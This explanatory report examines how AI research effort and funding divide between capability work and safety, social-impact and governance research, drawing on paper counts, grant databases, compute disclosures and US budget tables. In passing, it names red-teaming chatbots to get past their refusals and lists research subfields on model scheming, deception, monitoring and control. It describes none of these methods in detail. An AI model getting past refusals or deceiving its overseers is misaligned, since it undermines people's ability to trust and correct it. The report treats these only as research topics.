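# How AI research funding is divided between capabilities and societal needs

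## What is being compared and how it is measured

Companies, governments and philanthropic foundations pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this research aims to make AI systems more capable, for example at recognising speech, translating, writing software or reasoning. Other work studies how those systems affect people and institutions, or tries to reduce the harm they cause. Researchers and funders have long disagreed about how money and effort are divided between the two, and whether that division is what society needs.

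Nobody keeps accounts that divide AI research funding between capabilities and societal needs. Even for government grants alone, there was no comprehensive way to compare countries and agencies, according to *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, which describes a pilot study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Companies disclose less than governments do. Almost every figure in the dispute therefore comes from counting something else, such as papers, and depends on how someone classified them.

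### The kinds of research

| Kind of research | What it sets out to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Make AI systems do more, or do it better | A speech recogniser that makes fewer mistakes in a noisy room |
| Safety research | Keep AI systems from causing unintended or catastrophic harm | Attacking a chatbot to find requests that get past its refusals ("red-teaming") |
| Social-impact research | Find out how AI affects people and institutions | A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a health algorithm that under-referred Black patients |
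| Governance research | Examine the laws, standards and institutions that could steer AI | A comparison of the safety policies that leading AI developers publish |
| AI for social good | Apply AI to problems such as health, poverty or climate | A network that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays |

AI for social good means applying AI to a social problem, for example by training a network to detect tuberculosis. Social-impact research studies AI's effects, for example by checking whether that network misses more cases among women. In much of the literature, "AI ethics" covers both social-impact and governance research.

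Of all the categories, researchers agree least on what counts as safety. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University began tracking safety publications, it found no accepted definition, so its staff wrote their own. They define safety research as work meant to ensure that deployed AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. This includes research on bias, explainability and robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are noisy or hostile). It excludes general gains in accuracy, most work on privacy and public policy, and indirect effects, such as that AI could one day destabilise governments.

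In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) defined "safety" much more narrowly when they sorted 69,290 conference papers. They limited it to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with building weapons, because the leading developers' own safety policies have that scope. They mostly classified work on social bias as ethics, and they put work on the robustness of narrow vision systems in a separate reliability category.

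The measured share of safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined, so two people could count the same conference papers correctly and report very different shares. This also applies to the often-quoted figure of about 2% of AI papers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which had sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety, and they classed 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two teams agreed 81% of the time on ethics papers.

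### Projects with two purposes

Even under an agreed definition, some projects would fit both categories. One example is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A model trained only to continue internet text does not reliably answer questions. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The resulting model is far more useful because it follows instructions, and safer because it refuses dangerous requests more often.

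Silva and Oduro put "alignment training" of this sort in the safety class, where it accounts for 398 of 2,182 papers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count much of it as capability work. Their proposal for slowing AI development puts any computing that improves capabilities in that category, even if it also improves safety.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary between capabilities and safety work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count safety work as capabilities work by mistake than the reverse, because they want a limit that companies cannot dodge by relabelling their work. Using their rule to measure how much safety research exists, however, would give too low a total. A proposal in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the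 US frontier* avoids having to classify each experiment. Companies would have to devote a minimum amount of computing to safety and publish all the code and outputs from it, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the work had been published and would not have to decide what each experiment was for.

A project that trains a network to spot tumours in scans is computer vision research by technique and AI for social good by purpose. The OECD pilot counted a project as AI-related if it built AI tools or used existing ones to contribute something new to a field such as medicine. It then grouped projects by topic, with computer vision under one theme and medical applications under another. The tumour project could end up in either, depending on the words in its abstract. Counting the first theme as "capabilities" and the second as "societal benefit" would therefore give a split that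 partly reflects how applicants write. The pilot also had no separate theme for social-impact research, which it grouped with education and training.

### Who pays, and what they report

Companies probably fund more AI research than anyone else, but they disclose the least about its purpose. The OECD found almost $3.6 billion of AI-related projects in 13 government funding streams in 2019. Alphabet, Google's parent, had reported $20 billion of research and development (R&D) the year before, though that figure covers everything the company develops, not only AI. US government statisticians conservatively estimated that AI accounted for $9 billion of the more than $160 billion that businesses spent on software R&D. Company accounts typically give one total for R&D and don't list safety spending separately.

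A few companies have begun to report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included this as one of three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026.

Governments publish more. Many funding agencies keep databases of projects with titles, abstracts and amounts. Some of these databases are closed to outsiders, so the OECD sends agencies search scripts to run themselves. Philanthropic foundations often list each grant with its recipient and purpose, and in the United States private foundations must list their grants in a public tax return. Foundations usually state when a grant is for AI safety or governance, so their funding is the most clearly labelled, though it is probably also the smallest source.

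### Money that is not research funding

Most headline figures for AI spending cover investment in companies, data centre construction, or purchases of AI products, whereas research funding pays for new knowledge. In *Putting the AI cart before the AI horse* (2024), Slavkovik, who heads a department of information science at the University of Bergen, complained that policy makers keep confusing AI research with AI business. Slavkovik wrote that much of the money European governments pledged after the success of ChatGPT was for innovation, not research. The OECD similarly distinguishes R&D, which has to break new ground, from the use of standard AI tools in familiar settings. A ministry that buys chatbot licences for its staff is therefore buying a product rather than funding research.

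Data centres distort the comparison most. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, for serving customers as well as for research and training. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Ownership is also a poor guide to how much computing a developer uses, because some developers mostly rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates use from ownership.

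Spending on data-centre construction includes the cost of running everybody's products, while safety grants pay only for research. The ratio between them will be large, but it is a poor measure of research priorities. Excluding every data centre would also be wrong, because companies do capability research largely by running experiments and training models, which requires the chips.

The same confusion can inflate safety figures. Dean and Larsen list separately the classifiers that monitor customer traffic for misuse. Running those classifiers protects people but produces no new knowledge, so part of a company's "safety spending" may be an operating cost.

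### Papers, grants, computing and people

Since nobody reports spending by purpose, analysts use proxies that they can count instead. Papers are the easiest to count because the proceedings are public. The OECD points out that using publications this way assumes a direct relationship between spending and output. That assumption is generous, because a legal analysis may cost a few months' salary and a language-model experiment may cost millions of dollars in computing, yet each yields one paper.

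Coverage is also incomplete. Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts from the main tracks of ten conferences, which leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports. ETO ran its classifier only on English-language articles. Both counts miss the safety work that companies never publish and the capability work that they keep from competitors, and it is hard to know which omission is larger.

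Grant records give amounts of money, but it is hard to identify which grants to count. The OECD team searched project abstracts for key terms. One unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", was enough to classify a project as AI-related, but an abstract with only ambiguous terms, such as "neural network", which can also mean a biological one, needed at least two of them. This method can count a biology project that uses machine learning for a single step, and it might miss a sociologist's study of automated hiring if the abstract uses other words.

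Computing power is the newest proxy. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety research used 6% of the company's AI R&D computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the disclosure. This figure covers one week at one company and relies on the company's own categories. Park notes that an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work.

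Computing also leaves out labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under these exponents, doubling only the computing multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, while doubling only the labour multiplies it by about 1.46. A measure based only on computing would show a doubling of effort in the first case and no change in the second. The exponents are a modelling choice for progress in AI software, and safety research may need a different mix.

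The omission is worse for social-impact and governance research, because interviews with workers and analyses of statutes need hardly any computing. Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which is sensible if the aim is to slow capability gains. But using the same approach to measure how much research serves society would leave out most of the work in both fields.

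Counting people fixes part of this, but it gives a doctoral student who helped with a single safety paper the same weight as someone who has worked on nothing else for five years. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 4,564 of the 20,690 authors had more than one paper in the collection. Papers purely about ethics slightly outnumber those purely about safety, by 2,959 to 2,874, but more authors wrote only on safety (9,634) than only on ethics (7,264). Another 3,792 mixed the two.

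### Supply and need

Papers, grants, computing and headcount all measure supply. Showing a gap also requires a measure of need, which most studies don't include. A small share of funding isn't necessarily too small. If a carmaker spends 2% of its development budget on crash tests, whether that is enough depends on how many deaths another million dollars would prevent, which economists call the marginal return.

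Societal need is the harder side of the comparison to measure, partly because people disagree about which harms should count most. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", in which critics hold that a focus on unlikely catastrophes draws money and talent away from harm that AI already does. Silva and Oduro make the related argument that the safety field has left out people it claims to protect. As evidence, they report that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they examined mention race, and none names Black communities. A reader who gives priority to preventing human extinction could accept these counts and still conclude that society needs more of the research Silva and Oduro criticise.

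The categories also do not correspond exactly to societal need. Slavkovik gives the example of language models, which work less well in Spanish than in English because over half of the internet's resources are in English and Spanish has about a tenth of the English footprint. Slavkovik argued that finding a cheaper and greener way to build models for each language was a problem for basic research, and that public money should fund it. This is capability research by most definitions, so a measure of need that counted only safety and social-impact projects would miss it.

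## Counts of published research papers

The most widely quoted figure on how AI research is divided, that only about 2% of it concerns safety, comes from counts of published papers. In a newer count of papers at three leading conferences, the share for 2026 was 8.3%. Both figures can be right, but they measure shares of papers rather than funding.

### The count across all of AI

The 2% figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI research* covers about 1.2 million articles from 2017 to 2022.

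| Topic | Articles, 2017–2022 | Share of AI articles | Growth, 2017 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | about 400,000 | 32% | 121% |
| Robotics | about 185,000 | 15% | 54% |
| Natural language processing | about 135,000 | 11% | 104% |
| Safety | roughly 24,000 | 2% | 315% |
| All AI | about 1.2 million | 100% | 121% |

The other 98% is not all capability research. The four topics overlap and together cover at most 60% of the articles, so at least 40% deal with something else. Some of these apply AI to other fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly a tenth of all AI research. A paper's topic is also a weak guide to its purpose. The breakdown has no separate line for speech or translation.

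Vision research grew as fast as AI research as a whole, so its share held steady. Safety output grew 4.15-fold from 2017 to 2022, while AI research as a whole grew 2.21-fold, so safety's share nearly doubled. If both grew at steady rates, safety's average share of 2% corresponds to a rise from about 1.3% in 2017 to about 2.5% in 2022.

ETO used a classifier to find the safety articles among the 1.2 million. Analysts first labeled a sample by hand, and ETO refined its definition of safety research over several rounds. Its staff then put together simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict whether an article was about safety. They kept the rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule flagged were about safety. ETO used these rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles. It trained the classifier on those labels, tested it on a separate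 set, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

Safety articles are so rare that even a small error rate can distort their count. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every 200 articles on other topics, about 6,000 of the roughly 24,000 articles it counted as safety research would be mistakes. It will also have missed some real safety articles. ETO acknowledges the false positives and asks readers to treat its totals as estimates.

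The classifier ran across the whole database, so one article can count under both safety and another topic. A paper on protecting an image recogniser from doctored photographs, for example, would count under both safety and vision. The safety total also includes some social-impact research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters, so adding a separate figure for fairness papers to the 2% would count some papers twice.

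ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moved the window forward a year, to 2018–2023, and found about 45,000 safety articles. Their number grew by 312%, but their share of AI research was still about 2% because the rest of the field grew too. Safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. By those averages, safety received about 3.5% of all citations to AI research.

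ETO's Research Almanac, the online database behind these figures, now covers 2019 to 2024. Its country tables give no world totals, but the totals can be estimated from the percentages. ETO lists 11,829 AI safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world's, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of all AI articles.

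Part of that apparent rise from 2% to 3% may come from revisions to the data. In the 2018–2023 edition, about 13,500 safety articles had American authors (30% of about 45,000). The next edition has only 11,829, even though it replaced 2018 with 2024, a year with many more articles. The drop is probably due to ETO's improved records of where authors work. Country figures are therefore not reliably comparable between the two editions, and the world share also warrants some caution.

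### Three leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers a much smaller and more selective set of papers. It includes all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. These are the three leading general machine learning conferences, and they reject 70 to 80% of submissions.

The team gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the title and abstract of each paper and had it choose one of four classes:

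- AI safety, which here means risks from the most advanced ("frontier") models and from misaligned ones, whose aims differ from what their developers intended
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The team then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to it. It also searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders in the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. The four classes are mutually exclusive, unlike ETO's topics, so a paper on racial bias in an image classifier would count under ethics and fairness, not safety.

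| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

The share rose about 25-fold, but it started from only nine papers in 2019, so a few more or fewer that year would have changed the multiple a lot. Measured from 2020, the share still rose about twelvefold. The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers rose from 101 to 370 while accepted papers rose by about a third. The definition may account for some of the increase, because it centres on frontier models and there were few of those to study in 2019.

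| Subfield | What researchers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer | 657 |
| Alignment training | How to train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | How to keep models working on inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | How to provoke failures before someone else does | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusals that block harmful use | 199 |
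| Scalable oversight | How to supervise models on work that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could help with, for instance, hacking or weapons | 55 |
| Monitoring | How to spot bad behaviour in a running system | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
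| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | How to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

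The four largest subfields account for 73% of the safety papers. Dean and Larsen would count many of the 457 papers on alignment training as capability research. Excluding all 457 lowers the overall share of safety papers from 4.2% to 3.4%.

The conferences accepted 26 papers on policy and governance, about one in every 2,100 accepted papers. This is weak evidence of neglect, because legal scholars and political scientists mostly publish in journals and policy reports instead. ETO's definition also leaves out most policy work, so measuring governance research would require a separate count.

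The write-up gives no total for the ethics and fairness class, though the team has released its data. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more papers purely on ethics than purely on safety, which gives a rough sense of scale. Their definition of safety was broader than the one used in the three-conference count, so ethics would probably be larger relative to safety in that count, at least until the surge in safety papers after 2023.

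The count excludes workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. This may be why it found so few papers on control and model organisms. The team therefore presents its count as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the size of the safety field. It also calls the border between safety and the neighbouring classes inherently fuzzy, and has published the language model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. The team considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that even people could reach contradictory verdicts. Some papers in the total may therefore be only loosely related to existential risk. The write-up reports no error rate against human labels, which would have been useful because the count depends so much on one model's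 judgement.

### Why 2%, 4.2% and 8.3% can all be right

| Safety share | Years | Papers in the denominator | Definition of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2017–2022 | About 1.2 million English-language AI articles | Broad, with bias, explainability and robustness |
| About 3% (calculated) | 2019–2024 | About 1.84 million English-language AI articles | Broad |
| 4.2% | 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers at three conferences | Narrow, centred on frontier models and misalignment |
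| 8.3% | 2026 | 11,979 papers at two conferences | Narrow |

Most of the difference comes from the years each count covers. Between 2019 and 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were on safety. ETO's share for the same six years is about 3%. The conference share is lower for this period, as expected from its narrower definition. The full conference share is higher than ETO's only because it includes 2025 and 2026, which ETO's data do not cover and which account for three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference count.

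The 4.2% figure hides the same trend because it pools eight years in which the share climbed from almost nothing. It describes only 2024 well, when the share was also 4.2%. Silva and Oduro used a similarly narrow definition to count papers at ten conferences and found a share of 3.1%.

The two collections differ in the kinds of papers they contain as well as in size. ETO's database includes journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints, according to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026). Much of this is applied work from hospitals and engineering departments. If doctors published another 100,000 articles on reading scans, ETO's safety share would fall even if safety researchers published as much as before, while the share at ICML would hardly change. It is unclear how much the choice of venue alone affects the share, because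 the two counts also define safety research differently. Separating the two effects would require applying one definition to both collections.

The 8.3% figure is the best of these for what leading machine-learning researchers work on now, while about 3% is better for the AI literature as a whole. Quoting 2% as the present share means relying on data that end in 2022 or 2023.

### The United States and China

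The Almanac's country tables for AI and for safety cover the same years and use the same method, so dividing a country's count of safety articles by its count of AI articles gives the safety share of its AI articles.

| Country | AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Safety share | Growth in AI articles | Growth in safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 119% | 365% |
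| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 35% | 66% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 212% | 1,481% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 48% | 119% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 43% | 139% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 14% | 130% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 43% | 137% |
| Italy | 42,216 | 1,047 | 2.5% | 70% | 176% |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 11% | 109% |

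Researchers in China published about 1.8 times as many AI articles as those in the United States, but 57% as many on AI safety. Safety therefore made up about three times as large a share of AI articles in the United States as in China. This gap narrowed between 2019 and 2024, as safety's share more than doubled in China and rose by less than a quarter in the United States.

Among the most-cited tenth of articles, China leads in AI as a whole, with 59,577 articles to 43,026 for the United States, but the United States leads in AI safety, with 1,643 to China's 916.

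According to Our World in Data, an article counts once for each country where its authors work, whatever their nationality. A paper written jointly in Beijing and Boston appears in the rows for both China and the United States. The data omit articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract. This must lower the Chinese totals, but it lowers the safety share only if Chinese safety researchers publish solely in Chinese more often than Chinese researchers in other parts of AI.

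Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, keeps a narrower and more recent count. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. That rate is about 180 papers a year, compared with an average of more than 1,100 a year for 2019 to 2024 under ETO's broad definition, so frontier work was a small part of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research.

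In its July 2026 report, Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese AI safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key groups had grown to 28, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Monthly counts can swing with conference deadlines, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute output at nearly four times the early-2024 pace to timing.

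More published papers do not necessarily mean more funding. EconoTimes points out that Concordia AI's figures measure neither funding nor jobs, and quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. This is an informed guess, based at least partly on conversations with employees, and CMLKevin and Sun were seeking donations and partners for their own safety project. If the estimate is roughly right, most of China's growth in safety papers has come from universities, and spending by its leading developers has changed little.

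### From papers to money

A share of papers equals a share of spending only if the average safety paper costs as much as the average paper on anything else. Let *p* be safety's share of papers and *r* the cost of an average safety paper divided by the cost of an average other paper. Then:

safety's share of spending = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

If safety papers make up 8.3% of all papers (*p* = 8.3%) and cost as much on average as other papers, they account for 8.3% of spending. Their share of spending falls to 4.3% if they cost half as much and to 0.9% if they cost a tenth as much, and it rises to 15.3% if they cost twice as much.

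Nobody has measured *r*, but among published papers it may not be far from 1. Some safety work is cheap. Each fellow at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gets $12,000 worth of computing, according to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, and some published papers used much of that allowance to build a dataset. Training a frontier model costs thousands of times more, but few papers of any kind involve doing so. Most AI articles come from universities and public institutes, where a vision paper may also require only one doctoral student and a few graphics processors. Microsoft, the most prolific company in the Almanac, accounts for about 0.25% of the world's AI articles.

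The larger problem is the research that companies do not publish, which probably includes much of the most expensive capability work. Paper counts overstate safety's share of spending if this research contains proportionally less safety work than the conferences do. Suppose companies spend four dollars on unpublished research for every dollar behind published papers. If 2% of the unpublished work concerned safety, safety's share of all spending would be (8.3 + 4 × 2) / 5, or about 3.3%, well under half its 8.3% share of papers. If 10% of the unpublished work concerned safety, the share would be about 9.7%, higher than its share of papers.

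The 8.3% figure more likely overstates safety's share of research spending than understates it, even though companies also keep some safety work private, such as tests of unreleased models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which relied on public information, put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. Those percentages are of all employees, including sales and support, so safety's share of research staff would be higher. Anthropic reported that safety used 6% of its R&D computing in one week of July 2026, which is also below 8.3%.

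Growth in papers is an even poorer guide to growth in funding. The three-conference team found links to the safety organisations and funders it tracked in only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. Such links appeared in five of nine papers in 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to reverse the trend. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was credited in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10. Most of the new safety papers thus came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Their salaries presumably came from universities, general science grants and company budgets, and many may have turned to safety without anyone setting aside new money for it.

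## Government grants and budgets

Government records give amounts of money, so researchers don't have to guess shares of spending from shares of papers. The records contain much less information about why an agency funded a project. The US government's AI research budget, for example, has no line for safety or for social effects.

### The OECD's count of AI grants

For *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, the June 2021 paper on the pilot study, OECD economists built their list of search terms in six steps:

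1. They merged two existing lists, one from the subject headings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from an influential research paper.
2. They used a standard tool, word2vec, to turn each term into a vector (a list of numbers). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.
3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals, and picked out words whose vectors were close to those of terms already on the list.
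4. They deleted terms that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with the agencies' own project databases, which added terms that applicants use.
6. They divided the list into unambiguous "core" terms and ambiguous "non-core" terms, which count only if an abstract contains at least two.

The usual measure of how close two vectors *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

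similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the words have little in common. This way, "machine learning" can lead to "deep learning" even if nobody put the second term on the list.

The list follows the vocabulary of AI journals, so the count probably misses a larger share of social-impact research than of capability research. That would make public funding look more skewed toward capabilities than it is.

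The 13 funding streams came from eight countries and the European Union. They included the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the United States, the UK research councils, Innovate UK, and the main EU research programmes. The rest came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain. Germany, China and defence agencies were not covered.

AI-related funding in these streams rose about 17-fold, from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The OECD notes that this slightly overstates the growth, because some streams had no data for the early years. In the nine streams with consistent data, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. Science|Business' *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that part of this increase is inflation, since the figures are in current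 prices. The total fell in 2006–07, when the EU cut its funding, and in 2014, when the NIH did. EU funding doubled in 2019, which made the EU the largest single source.

AI also took up a growing share of some agencies' budgets. Its share of NSF funding rose from 1.1% in 2001 to 14.5% in 2019, according to a summary of the study by ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank. The UK research councils, Innovate UK and the Dutch Research Council each put 10% to 15% of their 2019 funding into AI.

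To find out what the money was for, the economists used a statistical technique called Latent Dirichlet Allocation. It treats every abstract as a mixture of topics, and every topic as a set of words with different probabilities:

P(word in abstract) = sum over topics of P(word given topic) × P(topic given abstract)

The software looks for the topics that best account for the words in the abstracts. The economists ran it separately for each agency, compared the results by hand, and settled on 21 topics under five themes.

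| Theme | Examples | Closest kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| General AI techniques | Machine learning | Mostly capability research |
| AI fields | Computer vision, language processing | Mostly capability research |
| AI prerequisites and impact | Education and training, social impact | Social-impact research mixed with the training of specialists |
| Medical applications | AI tools for medicine | Mostly AI for social good |
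| Other applications | Business, social sciences | Mixed |

The third column is an interpretation and does not come from the study. The most common projects were about AI fields or techniques in six of the 13 streams and about applications in the other seven. "Prerequisites and impact" was not the most common category in any stream, even with education and training included.

This is reasonable evidence that social-impact research was a minor part of public AI funding up to 2019. It is weaker evidence of how small that part was, because the breakdown by theme counts projects rather than dollars. It also provides little evidence about safety research. Topic models find subjects that many abstracts share, so a few dozen safety projects would probably be scattered among other topics. Finally, the data end three years before ChatGPT was released.

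The OECD appears not to have repeated the AI count, though its researchers have used the same database, Fundstat, for other questions. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) examined pandemic research. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (2025) introduced a classifier trained on researchers' own judgements of which UN Sustainable Development Goals their work serves. The classifier could show how many AI grants aim to improve health or reduce poverty. It would be less useful for finding research on the harm AI does, since such a project might serve several goals or none.

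A newer European method would not provide the split either. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues estimate public and private AI investment in EU countries under four headings: skills, R&D, data and equipment, and other intellectual property. The R&D total would include safety and social-impact research without separating them from other R&D.

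### American grants

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) analysed 235,692 competitive US grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023. It classed 19,459 of them as AI grants, which made up 8 to 9% of the total each year. The NSF awarded about 8,800 of the AI grants, the Navy 2,300 and the NIH 2,000. Roughly a quarter of all grants from the Army, Navy and Air Force were for AI, compared with 13% at the NSF and 2% at the NIH.

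The study defined AI using a commercial database's category, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", which includes vision research and has no subcategory for safety or social effects.

In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify 58,746 NIH projects from the 2025 fiscal year, which began in October 2024, by their titles, abstracts and project terms. They counted 9,363 of them, or 15.9%, as AI projects. The use of AI in medicine certainly grew after 2023, but the eightfold difference from Schoeberl and Dohmen's figure probably also reflects what each study counted. Schoeberl and Dohmen looked for grants in the field of AI, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal also included, for example, cancer studies in which machine learning played a substantive part.

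Nananukul and Kejriwal found that 79% of the AI projects were at the research and development stage, while 14.7% involved clinical deployment or implementation. Cancer, ageing and mental health received 50.1% of the AI funding. They describe health disparities, the subject of 5.7% of the AI work, as severely underrepresented.

That conclusion needs a comparison with the share of disparities research among NIH projects that don't use AI. If that share is also about 6%, the low figure reflects the agency's general priorities more than anything specific to AI. The 5.7% can also include AI for social good, such as a project that uses machine learning to find out why rural patients die younger, so it doesn't measure research on AI's social impact.

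*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the NSF's 2026 budget request, lists the agency's AI funding by directorate. In 2024, the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences had $12.4 million of the $635.7 million total, or 2%. The computing directorate had $342.2 million, more than half. For 2026, the agency requested $655.2 million for AI, including $15 million, or 2.3%, for the social sciences.

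The 2% may understate the NSF's spending on social-impact research, because computer scientists who study algorithmic fairness usually apply to the computing directorate. It may also overstate it, because some social scientists use AI only as a tool, for example to analyse survey answers. Even if the true amount were three times as large, it would be only 6% of the agency's AI funding.

### The federal research budget

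The broadest US figures come from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing and networking. NITRD (2024) reported $2,977.5 million enacted for AI research in 2024 and $3,316.1 million requested for 2025. NITRD describes these on its web page as "nondefense" investments, but the underlying table includes the Defense Department. The department's research agency DARPA, the armed services and other defence bodies account for $714.5 million of the 2024 total, or 24%. Without them, the total is $2,263 million.

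Agencies divide their spending among 12 technical categories, some of which are combined here:

| Category | AI research enacted for 2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (the main line) | 1,789.0 |
| Large-scale data management and analysis | 466.5 |
| High-capability computing | 191.0 |
| Human interaction with computers | 167.8 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 78.9 |
| Software quality and productivity | 78.2 |
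| Networks, networked physical systems and electronics | 76.5 |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 69.1 |
| Education and workforce | 60.5 |
| **Total** | **2,977.5** |

The main line holds 60% of the money. NITRD's examples of work in this line include machine vision, computational linguistics, chips designed for neural networks, and security problems unique to AI, such as an attacker's ability to "exploit flaws in an AI system's goals". The published table therefore combines vision research, language research and at least one kind of safety research in a single number, so readers can't tell from it how much each receives.

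The government does treat safety and social effects as distinct aims elsewhere. NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report* describes agencies' work under each of nine national strategies. The third is to understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and the fourth is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. If agencies labelled their spending by strategy, the split would be visible, although many projects would fit under more than one.

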